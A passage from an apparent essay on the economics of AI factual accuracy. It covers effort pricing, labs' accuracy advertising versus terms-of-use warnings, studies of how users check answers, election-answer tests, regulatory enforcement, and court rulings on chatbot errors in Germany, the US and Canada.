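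The effort setting may matter more than the choice of model. By Terra's figures, raising the effort from low to maximum avoids about 12 errors per hundred questions. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens at low effort and 20,000 at maximum (both numbers are invented). At Terra's API price of $5 per million output tokens, the extra effort costs 9.5 cents per answer, or about 77 cents for each error avoided. That is worth paying for questions about a tax return or a drug dose.

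A company that gives answers away can't easily collect the 77 cents. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each asked ten questions, maximum effort on all of them would add more than $1 billion a week at those prices. OpenAI's ads were bringing in about that much per year at the end of August. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower than its prices, and most questions don't need so much effort. Still, a company with that many free users has reason to make low effort the default, even when the extra accuracy is worth more to many users than it costs to produce.

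A button that makes the model spend more effort on a question is a sensible compromise if people press it for the right questions. But people are bad at judging from the answers which questions the model is likely to get wrong. The developer can decide better, because it can train the model to recognise risky questions and spend more effort on them without being asked.

### What laboratories put first

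The leading laboratories don't publish how much they spend on improving their models' factual accuracy. Even they would find it hard to calculate, since the same training run can improve a model's coding, politeness and accuracy. The available evidence on their priorities is indirect, and most of it comes from OpenAI.

Factual accuracy was not prominent in the July 2026 launch document for GPT-5.6. The document opens with intelligence per token and "stronger performance per dollar". Its tables list 39 results in 11 categories, including coding, cybersecurity and the ability to speed up AI research. None is a dedicated test of hallucination, although one is Artificial Analysis' overall index, which by April included AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that covers hallucination.

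By autumn this had changed. In August OpenAI promoted the new ChatGPT models partly on their factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September, lists factuality second among its result headings, after professional work and ahead of coding. October's Terra announcement has a heading about "a significant step up on factuality and coding".

Launch documents are advertisements, so they show what a company thinks its customers want to hear, not how it divides its budget. They are still useful evidence about market incentives, because OpenAI would be unlikely to advertise factuality if it thought buyers didn't care. But companies also advertise whatever went well. GPT-5.6 Sol had a much higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September, so the company had weaker factuality results to advertise in July.

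Advertised numbers can also change after they are published. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that OpenAI had changed several results on the day of the launch. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The revision changed Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that users could make meaningful comparisons. Such changes make it harder for buyers to judge what an improvement is worth.

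The spending that OpenAI chooses to publicise is on security and faster research. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used about 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia A100 chip or the equivalent) on automated attempts to get past the model's safeguards against misuse. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. It also reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In September, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at API prices. The company gives no comparable figures for work on factual errors, though that doesn't prove it spends little on them.

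Speed competes with accuracy more directly. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), from another Chinese technology outlet, 量子位, reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-6 Instant starts answering questions that need a web search an average of 44% sooner than its predecessor. GPT-6 can respond faster by showing part of an answer while it is still reasoning or using tools, then adding what it finds. Users like a quick reply, but someone who reads the first lines and closes the app may miss a correction.

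The October models did better than their predecessors on almost all of OpenAI's factuality measures, so speed did not reduce accuracy overall. But their answers got longer. On a set of medical questions, Luna's average response grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289. If the number of factual claims grew in proportion, the error rate per claim would have to fall by 45% to keep the number of errors per answer the same. The user also has 81% more text to check, while OpenAI pays only for the extra tokens.

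### Accuracy as a paid extra

A provider that charges for extra effort, or for the tokens used in consistency checks, earns money from its model's unreliability. This could weaken its incentive to make the model more reliable.

If a deployer samples five answers per question at one cent each, and computing costs the provider 0.4 cents per answer, the provider keeps 3 cents per question. If the provider then improves the model so that a single answer is as reliable as five checked ones, the deployer buys one answer instead of five, and at the old price the provider keeps only 0.6 cents. The provider would have to charge 3.4 cents per answer to earn as much as before.

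The deployer should be glad to pay that. It was spending 5 cents on tokens and 27 cents on staff reviews, so a model that needed no checking would be worth up to 32 cents per answer. A provider that can prove it has made its model that reliable stands to gain far more than it would from selling extra samples. But if the deployer doesn't believe the claim and keeps sampling, the provider has paid for an improvement that earns nothing. Competition strengthens the incentive to fix the model, because a provider that leaves it unreliable loses the whole 3 cents when the deployer moves to a rival that has fixed the problem.

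If an automatic check costs 4 cents in computing and needs no staff, a deployer won't pay more than about 4 cents extra for a model that makes the check unnecessary. As computing gets cheaper, the check does too, which lowers the most a provider can charge for built-in reliability. Good, cheap guardrails could therefore make products more reliable while reducing the reward for making the models themselves more reliable. The consistency results suggest a limit to this, because the check will miss errors that a model repeats every time, and only the provider can train those away.

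Independent companies that sell guardrails also depend on models continuing to make mistakes. But they can't make the models worse, and they have good reason to publicise the errors. Vectara's public leaderboard, for example, advertises the company's search software, but also gives buyers a free comparison and puts pressure on providers.

In OpenAI's recent releases, Terra's error rate at low effort, the cheapest setting tested, fell by more than two thirds, and the free Luna model improved almost as much as the paid Sol model. This suggests that OpenAI isn't keeping its basic product inaccurate to sell upgrades. A provider facing less competition might behave differently, and so might OpenAI on errors its customers are unlikely to notice.

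## Why do companies advertise accuracy and still tell users to check?

In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and called it "more dependable". OpenAI reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. But in its terms of use, OpenAI requires people to check ChatGPT's answers before using them and warns them not to treat the answers as a substitute for professional advice.

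A company can truthfully advertise accuracy and still tell users to check, since a model can become much more accurate and still make mistakes. But users who check a chatbot's answers lose much of the time it saves them. By giving both messages, the company can charge for the time saved by not checking while its customers bear the risk of errors.

### What companies advertise and what they promise

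OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant under the heading "Smarter, more accurate answers with less to sort through", but its *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to check every answer. The terms took effect on 1 January and cover individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. These users agree that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy" and won't rely on it as a "sole source of truth". They also agree not to use an answer about a person to make important decisions about that person, including medical, legal and credit decisions.

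The 52.5% figure doesn't help a user decide whether to check. It could describe a fall in the error rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. In the earlier example with $500 at stake, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 1%, so only the second fall would change whether that user checks. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) also gives a smaller figure from OpenAI, 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims, for difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors.

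The claims got bolder in September, when OpenAI credited its new flagship model with unmatched speed, accuracy and judgement in the most demanding professional work on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios cautioned in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that nobody yet knew how well the model would do such work in practice without critical errors.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective 8 October 2025) contain both messages. They describe the company as working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". Three sections later, users agree not to rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Anthropic also warns that an answer may look accurate because it is detailed or specific and still be materially wrong. This is more useful than a general warning because users learn which feature of an answer misleads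 people.

Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, effective from 24 October 2025, state that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that users shouldn't rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). This wording is odd because the same terms have a section on buying products through Copilot and make users solely responsible for tasks it carries out at their request. People rarely shop or delegate tasks purely for entertainment. The terms generally don't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work.

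Users noticed the clause in the spring of 2026. Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) in April that it intends Copilot for all uses, and ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports that the company acknowledged the wording needed an update. The clause is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft privately considers Copilot a toy, but it shows that a company's lawyers and marketing staff can describe one product in incompatible ways for months before anyone objects.

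All three companies refuse to guarantee accuracy in their consumer terms. Where the law allows it, OpenAI limits what it will pay for a claim to the greater of $100 or the customer's last twelve months of fees. Anthropic sets the same limit but counts only six months of fees. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. The limit is $100 for free users and for customers on OpenAI's $8 plan, who pay $96 a year.

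Most people never read these terms. They are more likely to see the short notice near the box where they type. In 2025, ChatGPT's notice was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," and Claude's was almost the same. These notices are easy to understand, but they give no error rate and stay the same whether the user asks for the capital of France or the dose of a heart drug.

### Why companies warn users

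The simplest reason is that errors remain and the company doesn't know where they are. In OpenAI's explainer on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues call the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and say that ChatGPT has it too. If a developer could tell which answers were wrong, it would correct or withhold them. A general warning covers the errors that remain after the developer has done what it can.

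A company with enough users has reason to warn them at almost any error rate. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each asked ten questions a week (an invented figure) and 1% of the answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give 120 million wrong answers a week. At one error in ten thousand answers, it would still give 1.2 million.

A warning may also limit the company's legal exposure, though courts don't always accept one as a defence.

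A warning also shifts the work of checking to users, at almost no cost to the company. If each of those 12 billion weekly answers took one minute to check, users would spend 200 million hours a week checking, the equivalent of full-time work for five million people. OpenAI surely doesn't expect this. Under the short notice, users only have to decide which answers matter and check those. But the terms require users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with no exception for unimportant answers.

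### How long the advice will last

In August 2025, a week after the launch of GPT-5, the journalist Heath asked Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, whether hallucinations would ever reach zero (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, The Verge). Heath had read GPT-5's model card as showing that about one response in ten could contain a hallucination, and said this was why he didn't use ChatGPT more.

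Turley replied that OpenAI would keep advising people to double-check until ChatGPT was "provably more reliable than a human expert on all domains, not just some domains". Until then, he expected people to use it as a second opinion. When asked whether the advice might end within a year, he said he would like that but had learned not to make one-year predictions. He was confident that OpenAI would eventually solve hallucinations, but also that it wouldn't do so in the next quarter.

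OpenAI's terms of January 2026 still required users to check, so the advice had outlasted the quarter.

Turley's condition is strict because it covers every domain, so the warning stays on all answers until the product meets the condition in its weakest subject. A developer could instead remove the warning from subjects where it had good evidence of reliability. Users would then learn something from seeing a warning, which they can't when every answer has one.

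The condition is lenient because human experts make mistakes too. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a comparison of ChatGPT, three legal research tools and lawyers working without AI. The AI products were accurate on about 80% of the questions, and the lawyers on 71%. By this measure ChatGPT had already beaten the experts in one domain, but a client would still have been unwise to rely on it unchecked. The need to check depends on the error rate and the stakes, not on whether the AI is more accurate than a lawyer.

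Turley had a commercial reason for wanting to drop the advice to check. He told Heath that he wanted to pursue the uses where reliability matters most, such as medical and legal advice. He also thought people see a completely reliable product very differently from a very reliable one. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a user's willingness to pay for a better model jumped once checking was no longer necessary. The warning therefore hurts OpenAI's business by discouraging some of the most valuable uses.

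To drop the warning, OpenAI would also have to convince people that its model is good. The Decoder quotes Turley as saying of medicine that besides making the model good, "there's also work to prove that the model is really good". If a company improved its model without proving that it was good, careful customers would still check the answers.

### Do warnings change how people use the answers?

Warnings have some effect in experiments. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar and colleagues asked 419 people to judge true statements and statements with small or large hallucinations. Some participants were first warned that the content might contain hallucinations. The warning made people more sceptical of the false statements without clearly reducing their belief in the true ones, which is what a company would hope for.

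Bo, Wan and Anderson got a less encouraging result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They gave 400 people logic problems from the American law school admission test or asked them to estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, saw a model's advice and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw the uncertain parts highlighted or got advice that didn't state the answer outright. These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but participants also rejected more of the good advice, so they generally didn't get better at choosing which advice to follow.

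The results may differ because the experiments used different tasks. Nahar and colleagues asked people whether statements were true, so everyone was already looking for errors. People who consult a chatbot usually have another goal. Both experiments were also short, while a regular ChatGPT user has seen the same small-print warning hundreds of times. If people stop noticing it, the experiments overstate its effect in daily use.

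Source links can also weaken the warning, because they may reassure users more than the warning worries them. In focus groups that Penn State researchers describe in Penn State News' *Q&A*, a small group of participants, mostly from higher education, distrusted information from ChatGPT because it came without references, unlike information from Google or Wikipedia. Chatbots have since started to cite sources, which removes that reason for doubt. But in the HalluHard test, many claims still went beyond what their cited sources supported.

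### People check less as errors become rarer

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and a user checks 80% of them at random, catching every error in the answers checked. The user misses the errors in the other 20%, so 2% of all answers are undetected errors. A new version gets only 3% wrong, and the user relaxes and checks only 20%. Now 2.4% of all answers are undetected errors, so the user believes slightly more false answers even though the model makes less than a third as many errors.

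| Error rate | Share of answers checked | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 80% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 33% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.0% |

Checking less can cancel out a moderate improvement in accuracy, but not a very large one. With the new version, the user does better than before only if they check more than a third of the answers. Once the error rate is below 2%, the user does better even without checking any.

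The user may also be right to check less, depending on what an error costs. With the earlier figures of $5 per check and $500 per undetected error, a hundred answers from the old version cost $400 in checks and $1,000 in errors, or $1,400 in total. With the new version, the user spends $100 on checks and loses $1,200 to errors, or $1,300 in total. Checking all hundred answers would have cost $500 with either version, so the user saves $100 with the better model but still spends $800 more than necessary. If an undetected error cost $20 instead of $500, it would have been best to check nothing with either version.

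In practice, people choose which answers to check, and choosing well would catch more errors than choosing at random. But the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people are bad at choosing.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) found this kind of relaxation in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who assessed job applications with help from an algorithm. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one.

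People who do check are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

If reviewers of AI answers behaved the same way, a fall in the error rate from 50% to 1% would cut the errors they missed from 3.5% of answers to 0.3%. Missed errors would fall to about a twelfth of their earlier level, even though total errors would fall to a fiftieth. Finding tools in pictures is very different from finding a false claim in a paragraph, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that people who stop looking are a bigger problem than people who look and miss something.

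The standard warning, "Check important info", becomes less useful as users grow less vigilant. It works best when users regularly find mistakes and so remember why they should check. As the model improves, a user might see fifty correct answers in a row and start to treat the warning as a formality. The company's advertising reinforces this by telling people that the model has become more dependable.

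### What happened when others tested the claims

The best-known test of an accuracy claim was in legal research. By 2024 several companies were selling lawyers tools that combined a language model with a database of cases, and some advertised these tools as free or nearly free of hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested products from LexisNexis and its rival Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions.

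"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's tool and one of Thomson Reuters' tools hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so on about 33%. GPT-4, a general chatbot of the time with no legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

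The companies had two replies. One was that a promise of hallucination-free *linked citations* may mean only that each link leads to a real case, which can still fail to support the claim next to it. The other came from Thomson Reuters, which said its own testing showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers actually asked, whereas the researchers had included deliberately difficult ones. Both replies are reasonable, but a lawyer in a hurry could easily take "hallucination-free" to mean that the answers were right, and a tool that is 90% accurate still gets one question in ten wrong.

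These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about the current products. The more recent Vals comparison, from October 2025, didn't include the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters tools. In that comparison, ChatGPT with web search was about as accurate as three specialised products. If that holds more widely, a law firm that pays extra for a legal tool should ask what it is getting besides accuracy, such as access to cases that aren't on the open web.

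For the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a contractor collect more than 150,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The contractor used the exact wording of common Google searches about 63 close races and about how to vote. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of an October sample of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong about a stated fact. In 5.9% of the answers, the problem could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

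The products come with much the same advice to double-check answers, but their error rates differed widely. About a third of Claude's answers to questions about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Claude's result is surprising because an Anthropic model leads AA-Omniscience, the test of hard factual questions. But that test measures what a model remembers, and voting rules change between elections, so a model can remember an old rule correctly and still give a wrong answer. A model's reputation for accuracy on one kind of question can therefore mislead users about its accuracy on another.

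The companies replied in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), published by the American public radio network NPR. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If Anthropic is right, a business that builds a voter information service on Claude has to supply those safeguards itself.

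The nonprofit asked some of its voting questions in both English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Refusing may be better than giving a wrong date, but Gardner doesn't report how often the remaining Spanish answers were correct.

Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, also reported in September on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That standard is broader than Gardner's, so the two figures don't show that chatbots improved between September and October.

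The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for an address in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots failed to identify the address's congressional district in 48% of cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicised partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but Schaul and Duncan found that these didn't prevent significant errors. Many of the errors came from websites that were wrong and appeared to be partly written by AI. A partnership only helps if the model uses the trusted source instead of the bad ones.

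The advice to check is sensible for voting, because people can settle most questions on an official election website in a couple of minutes. Many people also won't find out that they were misled until they have missed the deadline.

### When an advertised answer is wrong

The most expensive chatbot error so far may have appeared in a company's own advertising. In February 2023 Google promoted Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, with an example in which the chatbot said the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A different telescope had taken that picture years earlier. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 8% to 9%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*.

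The false sentence probably didn't cause all of that loss, so the incentive to be accurate is probably weaker than the loss suggests. Microsoft had announced an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before, and the mistake confirmed investors' existing fear that Google had fallen behind in its main business. Bard later gave users many false answers that had no visible effect on Alphabet's shares.

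The episode gave companies a reason to be careful with examples that anyone can check. When Google opened Bard to the public the next month, it added a notice that Bard might display inaccurate information. A claim of "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" on an internal test is much safer than a sample answer, because nobody outside the company can check it.

### Enforcement against accuracy claims

Regulators can act when a company advertises accuracy it can't support. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Investigators concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

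Pieces denied wrongdoing and didn't have to pay a penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor confirm them. It also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

The original claim would take a great deal of testing to support. If a tester checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would therefore require checking about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At three minutes each, that takes 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one doctor. A single severe error would raise the required number. Any company that advertises a very low error rate should be able to say who checked its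 outputs.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought similar cases. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than tossing a coin. The resulting order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

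In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing service whose users could generate fake customer reviews, saying that the order placed an unjustified burden on AI innovation. That case was about what users might do with the tool. The Workado order, from the same year, suggests that the commission was still willing to pursue a company for advertising a false accuracy figure.

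Each of these cases involved a specific claim that an investigator could check against evidence. The large providers mostly avoid such claims. "More dependable" is too vague to disprove, and a reported percentage improvement over a company's previous model on the company's own test may well be correct. Enforcement against false numbers can therefore encourage companies to publish vaguer claims instead of building more accurate products. The Texas terms would help more if they applied to everyone, because OpenAI would then have to explain how it defined and counted a hallucinated claim, or pay an auditor to confirm the result.

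### Are the two messages consistent?

A defender of the companies can point out that people often rely on products that make mistakes. Even the best available map may omit a new road, so its publisher can reasonably advertise its accuracy and still tell drivers to watch the road. OpenAI claims that its new model makes fewer errors than the old one and admits that it still makes some. Users would be less well informed if it left out either statement. Turley's description of ChatGPT as a second opinion also fits a product that is useful but not a final authority.

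A critic can reply that the accuracy claim reaches people more forcefully than the warning, and at a different time. The claim comes with a number and a headline about having less to sort through, while the duty to check every answer is in a contract that few people open. The notice by the text box is too general to help users judge when checking matters. On this view, the company profits from users' trust but denies responsibility for it as soon as something goes wrong.

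Which reading fits depends on whether the product would still be useful to customers who obeyed the warning. A programmer who runs the code before using it still saves hours, and someone choosing a name for a boat has nothing to check. OpenAI could sell to both of them even if every user followed its terms. But where checking an answer takes as long as finding it, as in much legal and medical work, a customer who obeys the warning gains almost nothing from the product. Even if everyone at the company is sincere, a company that advertises improvements in medicine and law is promoting some uses that are worthwhile only for people who don't fully follow its advice.

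A seller confident in its product could offer a guarantee, which Akerlof lists among the remedies for buyers who can't judge quality. This would be very expensive for a free chatbot. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong and one wrong answer in a thousand costs the user $1,000. Compensation would average one cent per answer, or more than $6 billion a year for 12 billion answers a week. That is about six times what ChatGPT's ads were bringing in at the end of August.

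For a subscriber who asks the same ten questions a week, compensation would average $5.20 a year out of $240 in fees. At these invented rates, a guarantee for subscribers looks affordable, and it would give the company a direct financial reason to reduce errors. The actual cost would probably be higher, because people with the most at stake would be the most eager to sign up and, once covered, would have less reason to check answers. The company would also have to judge millions of disputes about whether an answer was wrong and whether it caused the loss.

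A narrower guarantee avoids most of these problems. A legal research company could promise to pay whenever its tool cites a case that doesn't exist, since a program can look up every citation before the lawyer sees it. The company would find it much harder to promise that each case supports the argument, which is what lawyers most need to check.

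## Do liability and insurance make errors costly for developers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't guarantee their chatbots' answers, but the law can still make a company pay for the harm its errors cause. The company then saves money by preventing those errors, including ones that would harm people who aren't its customers.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions, gets 1% of them wrong, and one wrong answer in a thousand causes a $1,000 loss. The total harm is $100,000, so halving the error rate prevents $50,000 of it. If the improvement costs $40,000, a company that pays for all the harm should make it. But if only one victim in five recovers the loss, the improvement saves the company only $10,000, so the company won't make it.

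Liability therefore works only to the extent that victims can discover an error, prove their losses and find a claim worth the trouble. In the best-known rulings on chatbot errors so far, the only award of damages was about C$650, paid by an airline.

### The Munich ruling against Google

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "yes". According to the overview, the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured people into subscriptions and often changed its name. The overview also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business and didn't mention the publisher.

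The publisher's lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs, but the court awarded no damages.

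German law requires ordinary search engines to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they only help people find other people's pages. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because the overview answered the question in its own words and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports a further reason: treating overviews as search results would leave victims with nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false claim and Google would be responsible only for obvious violations.

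Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a company remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have discovered the truth. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

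The court also noted that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might still help a company. But the warning would have to stop readers from believing a sentence that starts with "yes", and few people would want a summary they had been told not to believe.

The direct cost to Google was small, and the ruling may change how it handles complaints more than how often its overviews are wrong. The court was willing to consider a duty to check an overview that arises only after a complaint. A publisher accused of fraud will complain, but nobody has much reason to complain about a wrong date for a battle. The court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that this refusal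 may matter more to search companies than the finding about whose statement the overview was.

Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal, as Jacqueline So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

### Do other German courts agree?

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle in 2025 that a search company could be liable under competition law for an AI overview, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot made up.

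Four days after the Munich judgment, however, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because, as Grünecker explains, it thought users understand such texts as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin court had to decide whether the summary was the search company's own commercial communication, while the Munich court had to decide who was responsible for a false accusation. Despite these different legal questions, the courts disagreed about how ordinary users understand AI summaries, and experiments could help settle that.

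### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the first prominent US defamation case over a hallucination, brought by the radio host Mark Walters. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictional summary that accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was false.

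Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that the court gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read its repeated warnings. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. The case is therefore weaker support for disclaimers than it first appears. A reader who had never caught ChatGPT in a mistake might also have reasonably believed the output.

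The court's reasoning about fault matters most for incentives. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The court answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took". Under a negligence rule, a developer pays damages only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, and he didn't rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts industry-leading.

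A developer that already meets the industry standard does not reduce its liability by improving further. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

But the standard of reasonable care can rise as developers adopt better checks. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers when it had to answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. If most developers adopted a check like that for accusations against named people, a developer that skipped it would have trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care. A better-prepared plaintiff than Walters could then present the evidence he lacked.

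### American cases after Walters

Two later cases have progressed further, partly because they involve complaints that the companies allegedly ignored. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He first complained publicly in December 2023 and wrote to Google's lawyers in July and August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 statements, all dated after those letters. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements is true.

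On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the AI defamation suit *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Under Delaware's standard, the judge had to decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win, not whether Google was liable. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck dropped an earlier case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

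To show how far the statements spread, Starbuck cites the chatbot's own claim that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objects that the claim is unreliable, since Starbuck's whole case is that the chatbot gets facts wrong. The objection is a good one, but victims have difficulty proving their losses because false answers appear in private conversations and only the company has the records.

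The other case concerns James Keene, an author who says he was once an FBI operative. He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. *Google* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't take the overviews as fact. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in October Keene added an allegation that the false statements had continued until late September. If that is true, a year of litigation wasn't enough to make Google correct an error about one person.

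### When the deployer pays

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's website chatbot said that he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada refused Moffatt's refund request and later argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

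In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of it against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The customer's conversation with the airline's chatbot took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. The German law firm Kanzlei Dr. Bahr concluded that a company using a chatbot is fully liable for what it tells customers, and expected much the same result under German law.

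In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic medicine business whose chatbot had misrepresented its doctors' qualifications. The business's own web pages had never called its directors specialists, according to the text of the judgment from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The ruling wasn't final as of June, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

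These rulings give deployers a reason to be careful, but the awards are small. Few customers will spend months pursuing C$650, and an airline could lose a hundred such cases for less than one engineer's salary. Deployers lose more from lawyers' fees and from bad publicity, which depends on how many journalists write about the case.

### Invented citations and a consultant's refund

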